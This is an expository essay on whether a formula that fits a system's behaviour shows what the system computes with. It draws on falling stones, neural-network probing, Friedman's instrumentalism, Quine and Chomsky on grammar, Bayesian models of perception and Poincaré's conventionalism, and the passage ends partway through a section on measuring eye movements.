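# Measurement versus mechanism: does a physical description of behaviour show what a system computes with?

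## What is the difference between describing behaviour and saying how it is produced?

Physics describes how things behave in terms of quantities that an observer can measure, such as speed, force and energy. Some of the things it describes also process information, such as an eye following a target, a hand drawing a curve, or an artificial neural network predicting an orbit. These systems may compute with the quantities in the physicist's formula, or they may produce the same behaviour in another way. The formula can describe the behaviour exactly even if nothing inside the system represents any of its terms. Explaining how the system produces the behaviour requires an account of its mechanism: its parts, what they do, and how they connect. Neuroscientists, philosophers and AI researchers have argued over how far a good description of behaviour counts as evidence about the mechanism behind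 it.

### Three formulas for one fall

A stone dropped from a height of 20 metres is a good first case because hardly anyone disagrees about what goes on inside it. Near the Earth's surface, gravity adds about 9.8 metres per second to the stone's speed every second, if air resistance is small enough to ignore. After t seconds the stone has fallen ½ × 9.8 × t² metres, so it takes about 2.02 seconds to fall 20 metres. By then its speed is 9.8 × 2.02, or about 19.8 metres per second.

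Conservation of energy gives the same speed without using time. At the top, each kilogram of stone has 9.8 × 20 = 196 joules of potential energy, the energy it has because of its height. At the ground, all of this has turned into kinetic energy, the energy of motion, which is ½v² per kilogram at speed v. So ½v² = 196, and v = √392, or about 19.8.

The principle of least action, which the physicist Richard Feynman explained in *A special lecture*, looks stranger. It covers every way the stone could get from a fixed start to a fixed end in a fixed time. Each of these motions has an average kinetic energy and an average potential energy over the flight, and the stone follows the motion for which the kinetic average minus the potential average is lowest. For a one-kilogram stone, the real fall gives about −65 joules. Sinking at a steady 9.9 metres per second would give −49, and so would hanging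 in the air for half the time and then descending at a steady 19.8.

Feynman then proved that this rule picks out the same path as Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration. The proof adds a small deviation to the true path, with no deviation at either end. If the true path has the least action (kinetic minus potential energy, summed over the whole flight), the action cannot change in direct proportion to the deviation, since reversing the deviation would then lower it. This condition gives −m(d²x/dt²) − V′(x) = 0, where x is the height, m the mass and V the potential energy. For the stone, V is mgx, where g is the 9.8, so the acceleration is g downwards and the landing speed is again 19.8. Strictly speaking, "least" is too strong, because the proof only needs small deviations to make no first-order difference to the action.

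All three formulas fit the stone's fall. If any of them also described the stone's inner workings, the stone would need a running record of its speed, an energy budget, or some means of comparing its path with paths it never takes. Nobody expects to find these in a stone. Measuring the fall more carefully could not favour one formula over the others, because in this case the three are mathematically equivalent. It is common for more than one description to fit the same system. Eliasmith (2010), in *How we ought to describe computation in the brain*, points out that the same gas can be described by statistical or Newtonian mechanics, and the same computer chip by circuit theory or the theory of computation.

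A 2015 post on the blog Mind Hacks asks why the stone shouldn't count as computing, since its physical properties produce the same outcome as the equation, and engineers have built analog computers that use the physics of one system to answer a question about an entirely different one. The difference is probably that a voltage in an analog computer can represent the speed of a falling body elsewhere, whereas the stone's speed doesn't represent anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* makes the related point that people can model rocks, rivers and planetary systems on a computer, but it doesn't follow that those systems perform computations. What a system must have in order to compute is disputed, and on the most liberal definitions nearly everything qualifies.

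### Devices that give the same answer

Now suppose an engineer builds boxes that really are for working out the fall. When the user types in a height of 20, each box displays 19.8.

One box multiplies the height, 20 metres, by 2 and by 9.8, holds the product 392 in memory, and takes its square root. Another contains a long table of heights and landing speeds. It finds the row for 20 and displays the speed listed there. A third simulates the fall in steps of a hundredth of a second. At each step it adds 0.098 metres per second to a stored speed and reduces a stored height to match, until the height reaches zero after about 202 steps.

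The boxes look alike from the keypad but differ inside. The number 392 appears only in the square-root box, and only the stepping box has a speed that grows. To get the answers for the Moon, where gravity is about 1.6 metres per second squared, an engineer could change one stored number in either of these two boxes, and every answer would change correctly (to 8 metres per second for the 20-metre drop). In the table box, the engineer would have to rewrite every row.

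Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) discuss a similar case in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*. A program could correctly predict every next position in tic-tac-toe by looking up the sequence of moves in a table, but they think it is unhelpful to call that a model of the game. Their definition of a model therefore depends on what is inside a network, not on how accurate its predictions are.

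The difference matters in practice when someone alters the system. Eliasmith notes that the effects of new interventions are usually hard to predict from purely statistical descriptions, which predict some measurements from others without proposing a mechanism. There is a long-standing disagreement about whether that is a serious defect in a formula that otherwise predicts well. Instrumentalists hold that a theory is a tool for prediction and need not describe what is really there.

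In 1982 David Marr, a neuroscientist who worked on vision, gave the field its standard vocabulary for this distinction. He separated three levels at which one can understand an information-processing device. The computational level covers what the device computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The level of representation and algorithm covers how the device represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps that turn one into the other. The hardware level covers what the device is physically made of. Marr's example was a cash register. It adds prices because the bill should not depend on the order in which the goods reach the till. It can add in decimal or binary numerals, using wheels or transistors. A choice at one level leaves many options open at the others.

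The boxes all turn heights into landing speeds, so they are identical at the computational level, and they could easily have the same hardware. They differ in representation and algorithm, which is what the dispute over physical quantities in brains and networks is about. A formula that fits the behaviour constrains what the system computes, if it computes anything, but barely constrains the steps it takes.

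### Fitting, carrying information, computing with

People who say that a system "uses" speed or force can mean different things. They may mean only that a formula containing the quantity accurately describes the behaviour, whatever produces it. They may mean that an internal state carries information about the quantity, so that anyone who could see the state could estimate the quantity from it. Or they may mean that the system computes with the quantity, which requires an internal state that stands for the quantity and later steps that use the state in that role.

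A formula can describe a system's behaviour without showing how the system produces it. For example, a car's stopping distance is roughly v²/(2μg), where v is its speed and μ measures the grip between tyre and road. At 20 metres per second, that is about 29 metres on dry asphalt, where μ is around 0.7, and about 200 metres on ice, where μ is around 0.1. The formula works for an old car with no electronics. But while such a car rolls along steadily, its parts are in practically the same states on ice as on asphalt, so nothing in it carries information about μ.

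The angle of a car's speedometer needle carries information about speed, but it doesn't affect the engine. If the needle jams at 50, the car drives exactly as before. Cruise control does compute with speed. It stores the speed that the driver chose, subtracts the measured speed, and sets the throttle according to the difference. If a mechanic makes the measured value 10 kilometres per hour too low, the car will settle at about 10 kilometres per hour above the chosen speed. The needle and the cruise control may well share a wheel sensor, in which case the needle's position would predict the throttle setting without influencing it.

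Neuroscientists have a more exact way to express the middle claim. In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024) write s for a feature of the world and r for the brain's response. The entropy H(s) measures the uncertainty about s before r is known, and the mutual information I(s;r) measures how much learning r reduces that uncertainty. They define the sensitivity of r to s as I(s;r)/H(s), which is 0 if r doesn't help estimate s and 1 if r removes all uncertainty about s. The measure can mislead when features are correlated. If all the red apples in an experiment are ripe and all the green ones are unripe, a brain response to colour will look like a response to ripeness. Testing a ripe green apple would distinguish the two. They offer no such ratio for actual use. "Use implies causality", they write, and statistics of this kind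 are not enough to establish causes.

In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) add a stage between carrying information and using it, in which the information is in a usable format. The signals that leave the retina depend on which object is in view, so in that sense they carry information about the object, but the brain has to rework them considerably before any simple readout could identify a cat. Baker and colleagues do not insist on the strictest notion of representation for every purpose. On the loosest notion, a person's heart rate represents how excited they are, which is harmless as long as nobody concludes that the body uses heart rate to determine its level of excitement.

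### Inside brains and networks

A nerve cell, or neuron, receives signals from other neurons at contact points called synapses. If the combined signal is strong enough, the neuron sends out a spike, an electrical pulse that lasts about a thousandth of a second. A spike either happens or doesn't, so researchers mostly look at a neuron's firing rate, the number of spikes per second. A neuron that fires faster at the sight of ripe apples than of unripe ones carries information about ripeness, or about something that goes with it. Its effect on the rest of the brain depends on its connections and their strengths, which learning can alter. *What do we mean when we say the brain computes?*, an online essay by an experimental neuroscientist, puts the total at around 80 billion neurons with about 10,000 synapses each. The essay criticises neuroscientists for tending to treat the whole brain as a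 device for turning sensory input into behaviour. That picture allows for any amount of complexity, so it gives little idea of how the brain does any particular thing.

An artificial neural network is a program very loosely based on this plan. It has layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the layer before by adjustable weights, adds them up, and passes the sum through a fixed function. The resulting number is the unit's activation. In training, a procedure runs the network on many examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights by small amounts to reduce the error. The engineers choose the procedure and the examples, but not the steps by which the finished network gets its answers. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. A network trained on falling stones might resemble the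 square-root box, the table box, the stepping box or none of them.

To find out whether such a network carries information about a quantity, researchers run it on many inputs, record the activations in one layer, and train a simple statistical model, called a probe, to estimate the quantity from those activations alone. The probe is usually linear, meaning that it can only weight the activations and add them up. A more elaborate probe could pick up the height of the drop from the activations and work out the square root itself, so its success would not show that the network had computed the square root. Li and colleagues also require that the same kind of simple model fail on the raw input. Otherwise, a probe might find the height in the activations only because the height was given in the input.

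Using even a sound probe is like reading a speedometer. The network stays frozen while the probe reads it, and the procedure doesn't test whether later layers depend on what the probe found. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for studying language models, states the limitation as "Decodability is not causality."

Testing for use requires an intervention, a deliberate change to one variable to see what else changes. Jamming the needle was one, and falsifying the speed signal was another. In a network, researchers can overwrite an activation and run the remaining layers on the new value. The tools for brains are cruder but can still be informative. Pohl and colleagues cite a 1990 experiment on monkeys that judged which way a pattern was moving. The experimenters electrically stimulated neurons that respond most to one direction of motion, and the monkeys' reports shifted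 towards that direction. This kind of intervention can leave the picture on the screen unchanged, so that a change in the reports can't be due to a change in what the monkeys were shown.

A state's effect on behaviour shows that the state matters, but not yet what it represents. Researchers have known for decades that the optic tectum, a region of the frog's brain, responds to small dark moving spots and drives the snap at prey. Baker and colleagues say that researchers are still debating exactly what its activity represents.

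## If a formula predicts well, does it matter what happens inside?

Someone who only wants to predict when a frog will snap might not care what its tectum represents. The economist Milton Friedman defended that attitude in a 1953 essay. Critics had complained that economic theory treats businesses as constantly calculating profit, while managers who answered surveys described much rougher methods. Friedman replied that the surveys were irrelevant, because economists should judge a theory only by how well it predicts what it is meant to predict. Picchio, in *When the "Realism of Assumptions" Mattered*, cites the philosopher Daniel Hausman's estimate that Friedman's essay is the only one on method that many economists, perhaps most, have ever read.

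### Leaves and billiard balls

Friedman gave the example of how densely leaves grow on different sides of a tree. He hypothesised that they are placed as if each leaf deliberately sought as much sunlight as its neighbours allowed, knew the relevant physics, and could move at once to any free position. This predicts that leaves will generally be denser on the south side, but less so on the northern slope of a hill or where something shades the tree from the south. Leaves don't seek or know anything, but Friedman didn't count this against the hypothesis, because it concerns only their density. He still preferred the ordinary account, in which leaves grow better where there is more light, because it belongs to a more general theory that has survived many more chances to fail. He denied that he preferred it for the realism of its assumptions.

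The other example is an expert billiard player. Friedman thought one could predict the player's shots very well by supposing that he knew the formulas for the best directions of travel, judged the angles accurately by eye, did the sums very quickly and hit the ball accordingly.

Friedman was confident in the hypothesis because the player is an expert, and anyone who could not somehow arrive at much the same shots would not be one. He did not claim that the player works through the formulas, consciously or otherwise, and he offered no other account of what goes on in the player's head. If the player says that he "just figures it out", Friedman thought, this neither supports the hypothesis nor counts against it. He argued similarly that businesses that happen to act as if they were maximising their expected returns tend to grow, while the others tend to lose money and close, whatever their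 managers believe they are doing.

So Friedman's claim about the player is only that the formulas fit. It doesn't require that any state of the player's brain carry information about an angle, let alone that later steps compute with it. (Whether the formulas give the angle in degrees or radians is the physicist's choice, and no shot could show that the player prefers one.)

### When conditions change

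A formula can fit every shot a player makes on one table and fail on another. On a level table, a rolling ball that starts at speed v travels about v²/(2a) before it stops, where a is the rate at which the cloth slows it. If the player moves to a table whose cloth slows the ball half as much, the same stroke sends it twice as far. A player who calculated with a would need only the new value to get the next shot right. One who relied on the remembered feel of thousands of strokes would overshoot until practice corrected the habit. Years of matches on the old table might not reveal which method a player used.

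Hausman (1998), in *Problems with Realism in Economics*, makes the general objection using the example of a calculation program. All that matters about the program is whether it calculates correctly, but it is still worth studying how it works because nobody can check every possible calculation. Reading the algorithm may give further reason to trust the program, or show that it will make particular kinds of mistake. Hausman also uses the example of buying a used car, which Picchio retells. The buyer only wants the car to run safely, cheaply and comfortably, but a test drive samples a small part of the car's future, so it makes sense to look under the bonnet as well.

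Friedman's partial answer was to treat the conditions under which a formula works as part of the hypothesis. The usual law of falling bodies, for example, works for a compact ball dropped from a roof but fails badly for a feather, and physicists learn from experience when not to use it. Relying on experience is reasonable when failures do little harm and there is time to learn from them. It helps less when someone needs to know beforehand whether the formula will work in the next case.

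Friedman himself did not always wait for a model's predictions to fail before criticising it. In the 1960s many economists relied on the Phillips curve, a relationship in which unemployment was lower when inflation was higher. Some hoped that governments could use it to reduce unemployment by accepting a little more inflation. In his 1968 presidential address to the American Economic Association, Friedman objected that workers and employers would come to expect the inflation and allow for it in setting wages, and the gain in employment would then disappear. Picchio points out that Friedman was criticising the model's assumptions about people while it still seemed to be predicting well, at least in the short run. By his own 1953 standard, he had no grounds for that criticism. According to Hausman, the relationship then broke down when governments tried to use it to control unemployment.

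Most instrumentalists would have avoided this problem. As Picchio explains, they want a theory to be right about everything observable that follows from it. Friedman counted only the phenomena the theory was designed for, a standard that Hausman calls "narrow predictive success". The difference matters for brains and networks because a recording from a nerve cell is also an observation. An ordinary instrumentalist would want a model that mentions internal states to match those recordings too, and only the narrow standard gives a reason not to look inside.

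### Rules that fit and rules that guide

Linguists have a similar problem with grammar. Noam Chomsky claimed that every speaker of a language knows its grammar, although hardly anyone can state it, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* reports. The philosopher W. V. Quine asked how anyone could tell which grammar a speaker knows. In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, Quine (1970) imagines two schools in Denmark that teach English from different grammars, one an old-fashioned system based on Latin and the other the streamlined system of the Danish linguist Otto Jespersen. Both grammars allow exactly the same infinite set of sentences, and the boys at both schools end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit the speech of all the boys and of people who grew up with English, meaning that they describe it truly. But each grammar guides only the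 boys who learned it, and neither guides the people who grew up with English.

Quine writes that guiding "is a matter of cause and effect", whereas fitting takes only a true description. The law of falling bodies only fits falling bodies, as all three formulas fit the stone. For guidance, Quine also requires that the speaker know the rule and be able to state it. That suits schoolboys, but causal guidance and the ability to state a rule can occur separately. A car's cruise control can't state anything, yet its stored speed causes changes in the throttle.

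Chomsky claimed that speakers are guided by rules they cannot state. Quine found this interesting, if true, but asked what evidence could show that a speaker was following one of two equivalent grammars and not the other. Judgements about which sentences are well formed could never show this, because the two grammars agree on all of them. If one grammar divides a phrase ABC into AB and C, and the other into A and BC, asking native speakers which parts are "real" would not help either, because linguists don't yet know what that question means. Quine's most promising suggestion was to look at which transformations and inferences speakers are disposed to make or accept.

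For example, English speakers who accept "she ran up a hill" and "she ran up a bill" generally accept "up a hill she ran", but not "up a bill she ran". This suggests that they treat "up a hill" as a unit and "up a bill" as two separate pieces. A sceptic could reply that these are just more sentences, and that two grammars might agree on them too while dividing other phrases differently.

Chomsky replied, in *Reflections on Language* (1975) and elsewhere, that this is normal in science. Physicists also have finite evidence that is compatible with more than one theory, and they don't conclude that there is no fact about which theory is true. They look for more evidence and prefer the theory that explains more. Linguists can do the same, and they can use more than judgements about English. In *Knowledge of Language* (1986), Chomsky argued that even evidence from Japanese could help to decide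 between grammars of English. If children everywhere start with the same capacity for language, a grammar of English that conflicts with what linguists learn about that capacity from Japanese is unlikely to be the one English-speaking children acquire.

Chomsky seems right that a shortage of evidence is not a problem peculiar to linguistics. But Quine also asked what it would mean for one of several equivalent grammars to be the speaker's own, and the comparison with physics doesn't answer that question. Answering it requires an account of how speakers with different internal grammars would differ.

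### A language of a hundred sentences

The philosopher Gareth Evans offered such an account in 1981, using a small artificial language. *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* (Wright, 1986) sets out the details. The language has ten names (a, b, c and so on) and ten predicates (F, G, H and so on). Each sentence joins one predicate to one name, so there are 100 sentences. If a stands for John and F means "is bald", then Fa means that John is bald.

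Suppose a language has 100 sentences, each combining one of ten names with one of ten predicates. One speaker could master it with 100 separate rules, each giving the meaning of one sentence. Another could use 21 rules: ten that give what each name stands for, ten that give the meaning of each predicate, and one that makes a sentence true if its predicate applies to whatever its name stands for. Both speakers would understand all 100 sentences in the same way.

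Evans proposed that these rules describe dispositions, each with an underlying state that causes the behaviour. A speaker with the list has 100 such states, while a speaker with the shared rules has 20, one for each word. Two of these 20 states help produce the response to any sentence, and each state helps produce the responses to ten sentences.

This affects learning. Adding an eleventh name to the language creates ten new sentences. Someone with shared rules who learns the name from one of these sentences can understand the other nine at once, while someone with the list has to learn all ten.

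Damage also affects the two speakers differently. If a speaker with shared rules loses the state for a, they stop understanding all ten sentences about John at once but still understand the other 90. A speaker with the list could also lose ten sentences, but there are about 17.3 trillion ways to choose ten sentences out of 100, and only 20 of them give the complete set for one name or one predicate. If the losses were independent, they would almost never form such a set by chance.

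Losses need not be independent, however. The philosopher Martin Davies invented a case to show this in 1987, and the blog post *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (In the Space of Reasons, 2020) retells it. The speaker stores the full list of 100 meanings in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells. Two types of nutrient keep the cells working, and their supply follows the layout of the grid. When a supply fails, the speaker loses a whole group of sentences with a word in common, as if a shared rule had gone, but the sentences share only a supply line. The pattern of loss shows how the cells are supplied, and is little evidence of how the speaker works out what a sentence means.

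Davies therefore added a test of revision. Suppose a speaker who took F to mean "is bearded" learns from a single sentence that it means "is bald". If the speaker uses shared rules, they will then reinterpret all ten sentences containing F. In the grid, the nutrients keep the entries alive whatever their content, so correcting one entry leaves the other nine unchanged.

Revision can also distinguish theories that are much more alike. The rule for combining words could be built into each of the ten predicate rules, leaving 20 rules instead of 21. (Davies gave the article the subtitle "can a 5% difference matter?") If speakers began to use the combination of name and predicate to deny something instead of asserting it, a person with one general rule could change it once for the whole language, while a person with the 20 rules would have to change each predicate's rule separately. This comparison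 bears more directly on Quine's challenge than the contrast with the list does, because Quine already agreed that nobody learns every sentence of a language separately. He doubted that anyone could choose between two workable systems of rules, and these two would differ observably when the language changed.

Heal (1994) called this the best account then available of tacit knowledge, which is knowledge a person uses without being able to state it. But the blog post raises the suspicion that someone could devise another nutrient story, in which revisions spread in the right pattern for the wrong reason. Wright's objection is more basic. He argues that we could keep the list of 100 meanings and simply add that a single neural state is involved in understanding every sentence that contains a. That would account for the learning and the loss without saying that the state has anything to do with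 John. Wright also notes that Evans has 21 rules but only 20 states. Evans's definition of knowing a name already includes responding correctly when it is joined to a known predicate, so the combining rule adds nothing.

Wright's objection applies well beyond language. Patterns of learning and damage can show that many responses depend on one internal part. But as with the frog's tectum, we can't tell what that part stands for until we know what sets its state and how later steps use it.

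Evans did not attribute beliefs to the speaker. A rat that avoids a food which once made it ill shows a single fixed response, whereas a person who believes the food is poisonous might avoid it, hide it from the children, or serve it to an enemy. Evans thought the states behind the 21 rules were more like the rat's, since they are used only to produce and understand speech. The blog post concludes that "knowledge" is the wrong word for them. That may well be right, but a system can compute with a quantity without knowing anything about it in the ordinary sense.

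### Does perception use probabilities?

Psychologists have had much the same argument about Bayesian models of perception. Because the senses are unreliable, the observer in these models combines current evidence (the likelihood) with probabilities based on earlier experience (the prior). The model also specifies how bad each kind of mistake would be, and predicts that the observer will choose the response with the lowest expected loss.

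Suppose someone has to point to a hidden target on a line. Past targets were scattered around the zero mark with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the centre) of 2 centimetres. A blurry cue appears at 5 centimetres. If both the targets and the cue's errors follow bell curves, and the penalty for an error is proportional to its square, the best estimate is w × 5, where w = 2²/(2² + s²) and s is the standard deviation of the cue's errors. The person should point at 4 centimetres when s is 1 (w = 0.8) and at 2.5 centimetres when s is 2 (w = 0.5).

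In many experiments, people's average responses come close to figures worked out in this way. The philosopher Matteo Colombo and the neuroscientist Peggy Seriès argued in 2012 that researchers should, for now, treat the models as useful instruments for predicting and organising what people do in perceptual tasks, and not yet as descriptions of a mechanism. In Marr's terms, success at the computational level doesn't establish which algorithm the brain uses. Colombo and Seriès expected that the models could support a claim about the brain if they also made secure and informative predictions about its neural mechanisms.

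The philosopher Michael Rescorla defends a realist reading. On this view, the perceptual system really has states that assign something like probabilities to possible scenes, and the model describes, at least approximately, how those states change and interact. Rescorla doesn't need to say how neurons store the probabilities. Part of his case is that priors can be altered, with consequences that the model explains. For example, people generally assume that light comes from above when they see a shaded disc as a bump or a dent. In 2004 Wendy Adams, Erich Graf and Marc Ernst let participants touch the shapes, and arranged what they felt to match light from a different direction. The participants' later judgements of shape shifted accordingly. Their judgements of how light or dark surfaces were also shifted, although they had received no such training on that task. A realist can explain both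 shifts as a change in one internal assumption that both tasks use. An instrumentalist can put the same new number into the formulas for both tasks, but can't explain why the number should be the same.

This resembles the speaker who corrects the meaning of F once and then understands ten sentences differently. Laurence Maloney and Pascal Mamassian turned the idea into a general test in 2009. They showed that a process that hardly resembled Bayesian calculation could still combine cues almost perfectly, so good performance alone was weak evidence of Bayesian calculation. An observer might have learned a separate response for every situation in training, like the box with a table of landing speeds.

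Their remedy was to test whether people can transfer what they have learned. Suppose people practise with one prior and one set of costs, then with a second prior and a second set. The experimenter next pairs the first prior with the second set of costs. Someone who stores priors and costs separately, and combines them as the model describes, should respond well at once, but someone with a table has no entry for the new pair and will need practice.

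A test of this kind by Reneta Kiryakova and colleagues in 2020 gave mixed results. People learned where hidden targets usually lay, using cues of low and medium variability, and then saw a much more variable cue for the first time. The Bayesian model predicts that they would rely on the new cue less from the start, but in the first experiment they did not rely on it significantly less than on the medium-variability cue. When the researchers explicitly told people how variable the different sets of targets were, people gave the new cue less weight, but they were still far from the Bayesian ideal.

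The second result is hard to explain with a table alone, and neither result is what we would expect from someone who applies the whole Bayesian formula. People may keep some of its terms as separate, reusable quantities and handle others by rule of thumb. So it would be wrong to accept or reject a Bayesian model of the mind as a whole, because the prior might correspond to something inside even if the rest of the calculation does not. A physicist could use a complete set of equations of motion to describe a fielder running to where a ball will land, and the same caution applies there.

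### What the prediction is for

Hausman observes that calling a theory an instrument is ambiguous, because there are different kinds of instrument. A barometer helps people anticipate the weather, whereas a hammer helps them act. Moving the barometer's needle by hand will not change the weather. People need stable correlations to predict something and knowledge of its causes to control it.

Friedman's attitude is therefore good enough for someone who bets on billiards, provided that the player, the table and the rules stay much the same. It is also enough for a psychologist who uses a Bayesian model only to measure how far people fall short of the best possible performance. That psychologist would gain nothing from the claim that the brain contains a prior. Many useful formulas in engineering and economics also have terms that correspond to nothing inside the system, and this is not a flaw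 in them.

What happens inside the player does matter to the coach, who has to decide what to practise before a tournament on faster cloth. If the player uses something like a separate estimate of the cloth's speed, a few slow practice shots may correct all of the player's shots at once. If the player relies on remembered strokes, each type of shot may need its own practice. A doctor treating someone who has lost part of their language faces a similar choice. The doctor could not tell from a complete list of the sentences the patient used to understand whether relearning one word would bring back ten of them or only one.

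## Which parts of a measurement come from the measurer's choices?

Researchers who look for a physical quantity inside a brain usually start by measuring movement outside it. Some features of the resulting numbers come from the movement itself, and others from the measurers' choices. A billiard player's brain need not contain degrees, because the degree is a convention. People could have chosen another unit, and no observation would have contradicted them. It is harder to say where convention ends. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré thought that it extends to geometry. Walter (2009), in *Hypothesis and convention in Poincaré's defense of Galilei spacetime*, describes his doctrine as the view that the geometry of physical space is "a matter of definition, not of fact".

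### A world that shrinks towards its edge

Poincaré imagined a world inside a large sphere. Its absolute temperature is proportional to R² − r², where R is the sphere's radius and r is the distance from the centre, so the temperature falls from its maximum at the centre to absolute zero at the edge. Everything in this world expands and contracts with temperature to the same degree and immediately takes on the temperature of its surroundings, so the length of a ruler is also proportional to R² − r².

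Suppose the sphere has a radius of 100 metres and a ruler is 1 metre long at the centre. The ruler shrinks to 75 centimetres halfway to the edge, and to about 2 centimetres at 99 metres from the centre. An inhabitant who lays it end to end from the centre will need about 55 lengths to reach 50 metres, 265 to reach 99 metres, and 380 to reach 99.9 metres. The inhabitants and their steps shrink along with the ruler, so they never reach the edge, and as far as they can tell, their world is infinite.

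The inhabitants also find that a circle's circumference is more than pi times its diameter. The circle 50 metres from the centre is about 314 metres round, or 419 lengths of a ruler that has shrunk to 75 centimetres. Its diameter is about 110 lengths, so the ratio is 3.81 instead of Euclid's 3.14. They can't detect the shrinking by looking along an edge to check that it is straight, because Poincaré also made light bend in this world, along the routes that are shortest by the inhabitants' own rulers.

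The inhabitants could conclude that their rulers keep the same length everywhere, and that space has the non-Euclidean geometry of the mathematician Nikolai Lobachevsky. Or they could keep Euclidean geometry and add a force, heat, that shrinks everything as it moves outwards. Every instrument would give the same readings under either account. Poincaré compared testing one geometry against the other to asking whether some lengths can be expressed in metres but not in feet. He expected people brought up on Euclidean geometry to keep it because they would find it more convenient. If starlight ever seemed to violate it, they would say that light doesn't travel in exactly straight lines.

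### What makes two lengths equal

People in Poincaré's world could detect real heat, because heat affects different materials differently, as the philosopher Hans Reichenbach (1957) points out in *The Philosophy of Space & Time*, first published in German in 1928. People who measured with copper rods would get a different geometry from people who measured with wooden rods, so they would know that something was acting on the rods. Reichenbach calls such a force differential. A universal force affects all materials in the same way, and no wall can keep it out. Nobody can detect a universal force directly, because there is nothing unaffected to compare the rods with. Poincaré got the same result by giving every material the same rate of expansion.

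In Reichenbach's example, people live on a huge sheet of glass with a hump in the middle, and others live on a flat plane below it. On the plane, a universal force stretches or shrinks every object to match the shadow that the corresponding object on the glass would cast. Surveyors on both surfaces get the same measurements, and both report a hump. Reichenbach asks what entitles us to say that only one group is right.

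For Reichenbach, the question of which geometry space has is incomplete until someone decides what it means for two lengths in different places to be equal. That decision requires what he calls a coordinative definition, which ties a concept to a physical thing, as when people agree that a certain rod counts as one unit long wherever they carry it. The definition is arbitrary, but once people have adopted it, they have to discover the geometry by measuring. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hans Reichenbach (1891—1953)* explains that, in his view, observation tests physics, coordinative definitions and geometry together. Someone who changes one of them can keep the predictions the same only by changing another.

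### Can physics single out a geometry?

The usual objection is that some combinations of geometry and physics are much better than others. *Philosophical problems of space-time theories* (2011) replies to Poincaré and Reichenbach that physicists can't make their theories arbitrarily complex just to keep Euclid's geometry. A force whose only effect is to hide the true geometry looks like a poor addition to physics. Poincaré could answer that a simpler theory is more convenient, as he had argued, but not therefore true. However, he had expected convenience always to favour Euclid's geometry, and it didn't. Walter calls Poincaré's later attempt to defend Euclidean geometry against relativity "quixotic".

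Reichenbach thought some choices were better than others. In general relativity, gravitation affects all measuring instruments alike. According to Giovanelli's *'Geometrization of Physics' Vs. 'Physicalization of Geometry'*, Reichenbach regarded the instruments as free from deforming forces. Gravitation's effect on them then defines a single geometry, which is generally not flat.

Weatherall and Manchak (2013), in *The Geometry of Conventionality*, found that physics can supply the force a conventionalist needs in Newton's theory of gravitation but not in relativity, if "force" has its ordinary meaning. A metric is the rule that gives distances and times between nearby events, and Reichenbach had defined his universal force field as the difference between two metrics. Weatherall and Manchak constructed a case in which this difference is zero all along a particle's path. The particle moves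 freely according to one metric but accelerates according to the other, so a force that is zero everywhere on the path would have to be pushing it. They then proved more generally that when two metrics differ by a factor that varies from place to place, no force field that acts on particles the way an electromagnetic field does can make up for the difference.

Philosophers still disagree about how much this proves. Patrick Dürr and Yemima Ben-Menahem replied in 2022 that a conventionalist can reject the assumptions, for instance by letting the units vary from place to place or by allowing universal effects that are not forces in the ordinary sense. Mulder (2026), in *Conventionalism in general relativity?*, thinks the two sides were partly discussing different claims. The proof refutes the claim that any geometry can replace any other with the help of such a force. It restricts, but does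 not rule out, the weaker claim that each geometry has at least one rival that fits equally well. How much of geometry is conventional therefore depends on the physics and on which changes to it one will accept.

### Statements that survive a change of scale

Psychologists and mathematicians have worked out much more exactly what is conventional about units and zero points. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether human sensation can be measured. After seven years of debate its 19 members still disagreed, mainly about what "measurement" means. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946) suggested that there are several kinds of measurement, which we can distinguish by how far we could change the numbers without spoiling the scale.

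Numbers on football shirts are only labels, so any renumbering works as long as no two players share a number. The hardness scale for minerals puts them in order, so any change that keeps the order is allowed. Temperatures in degrees Celsius can be multiplied by a positive constant and have another constant added, as in converting to Fahrenheit. Lengths have a natural zero, so they can only be multiplied by a positive constant, as in converting feet to inches. Stevens called these nominal, ordinal, interval and ratio scales.

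The ratio between two temperature readings depends on where the scale has its zero. A day at 20°C has twice the Celsius reading of a day at 10°C, but in Fahrenheit the readings are 68 and 50, a ratio of only 1.36. Equal differences stay equal on both scales, since the rises from 10 to 20°C and from 20 to 30°C are each 18 degrees in Fahrenheit. Measured from absolute zero, the warmer day is about 3.5 per cent hotter, and this ratio is the same in any unit.

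Averages can go wrong in the same way. On the hardness scale, talc is 1, apatite is 5 and diamond is 10. A piece of talc and a diamond average 5.5, while two pieces of apatite average 5. If someone replaces each number with its square root, the minerals stay in the same order, but the talc and diamond average 2.1 and the apatite averages 2.2. Stevens advised caution about conclusions drawn from such averages, but he didn't want to outlaw them, because psychologists had often got useful results from them.

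Luce and Suppes explain where the permitted changes come from in *Representational Measurement Theory*, drawing on *Foundations of Measurement*, whose first volume they wrote with David Krantz and Amos Tversky in 1971. The theory starts with things that people can observe without numbers, such as which of two objects sinks on a balance, and what happens when two objects share a pan. The first question is whether some assignment of numbers matches these facts, so that heavier objects get larger numbers and two objects together get the sum of their numbers. The second is how many assignments do this. For weight, any two such assignments differ only by a constant factor. If a statement is true on one assignment and false on another, its truth depends on which one the measurer picked, so it can't be a fact about the objects.

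Even whether a formula adds or multiplies can be the measurer's choice. The mass of a block is its volume times its density, so the logarithm of its mass is the logarithm of its volume plus the logarithm of its density. Luce and Suppes show that when two factors combine in this way, the additive and multiplicative versions represent the same facts equally well. A times sign in a formula therefore doesn't show that anything inside the system multiplies.

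### Turning an eye movement into numbers

In *Cerebralization of mathematical quantities and physical features in neural science*, the neurophysiologist Laurent Goffart (2024) describes how researchers usually measure a monkey's eye movements. They attach a thin coil of wire to the eyeball, then seat the monkey with its head at the centre of a cube with two magnetic fields, one horizontal and one vertical. The fields alternate, so they induce a voltage in the coil, and the voltage changes as the eye turns. The researchers convert these voltages into angles.

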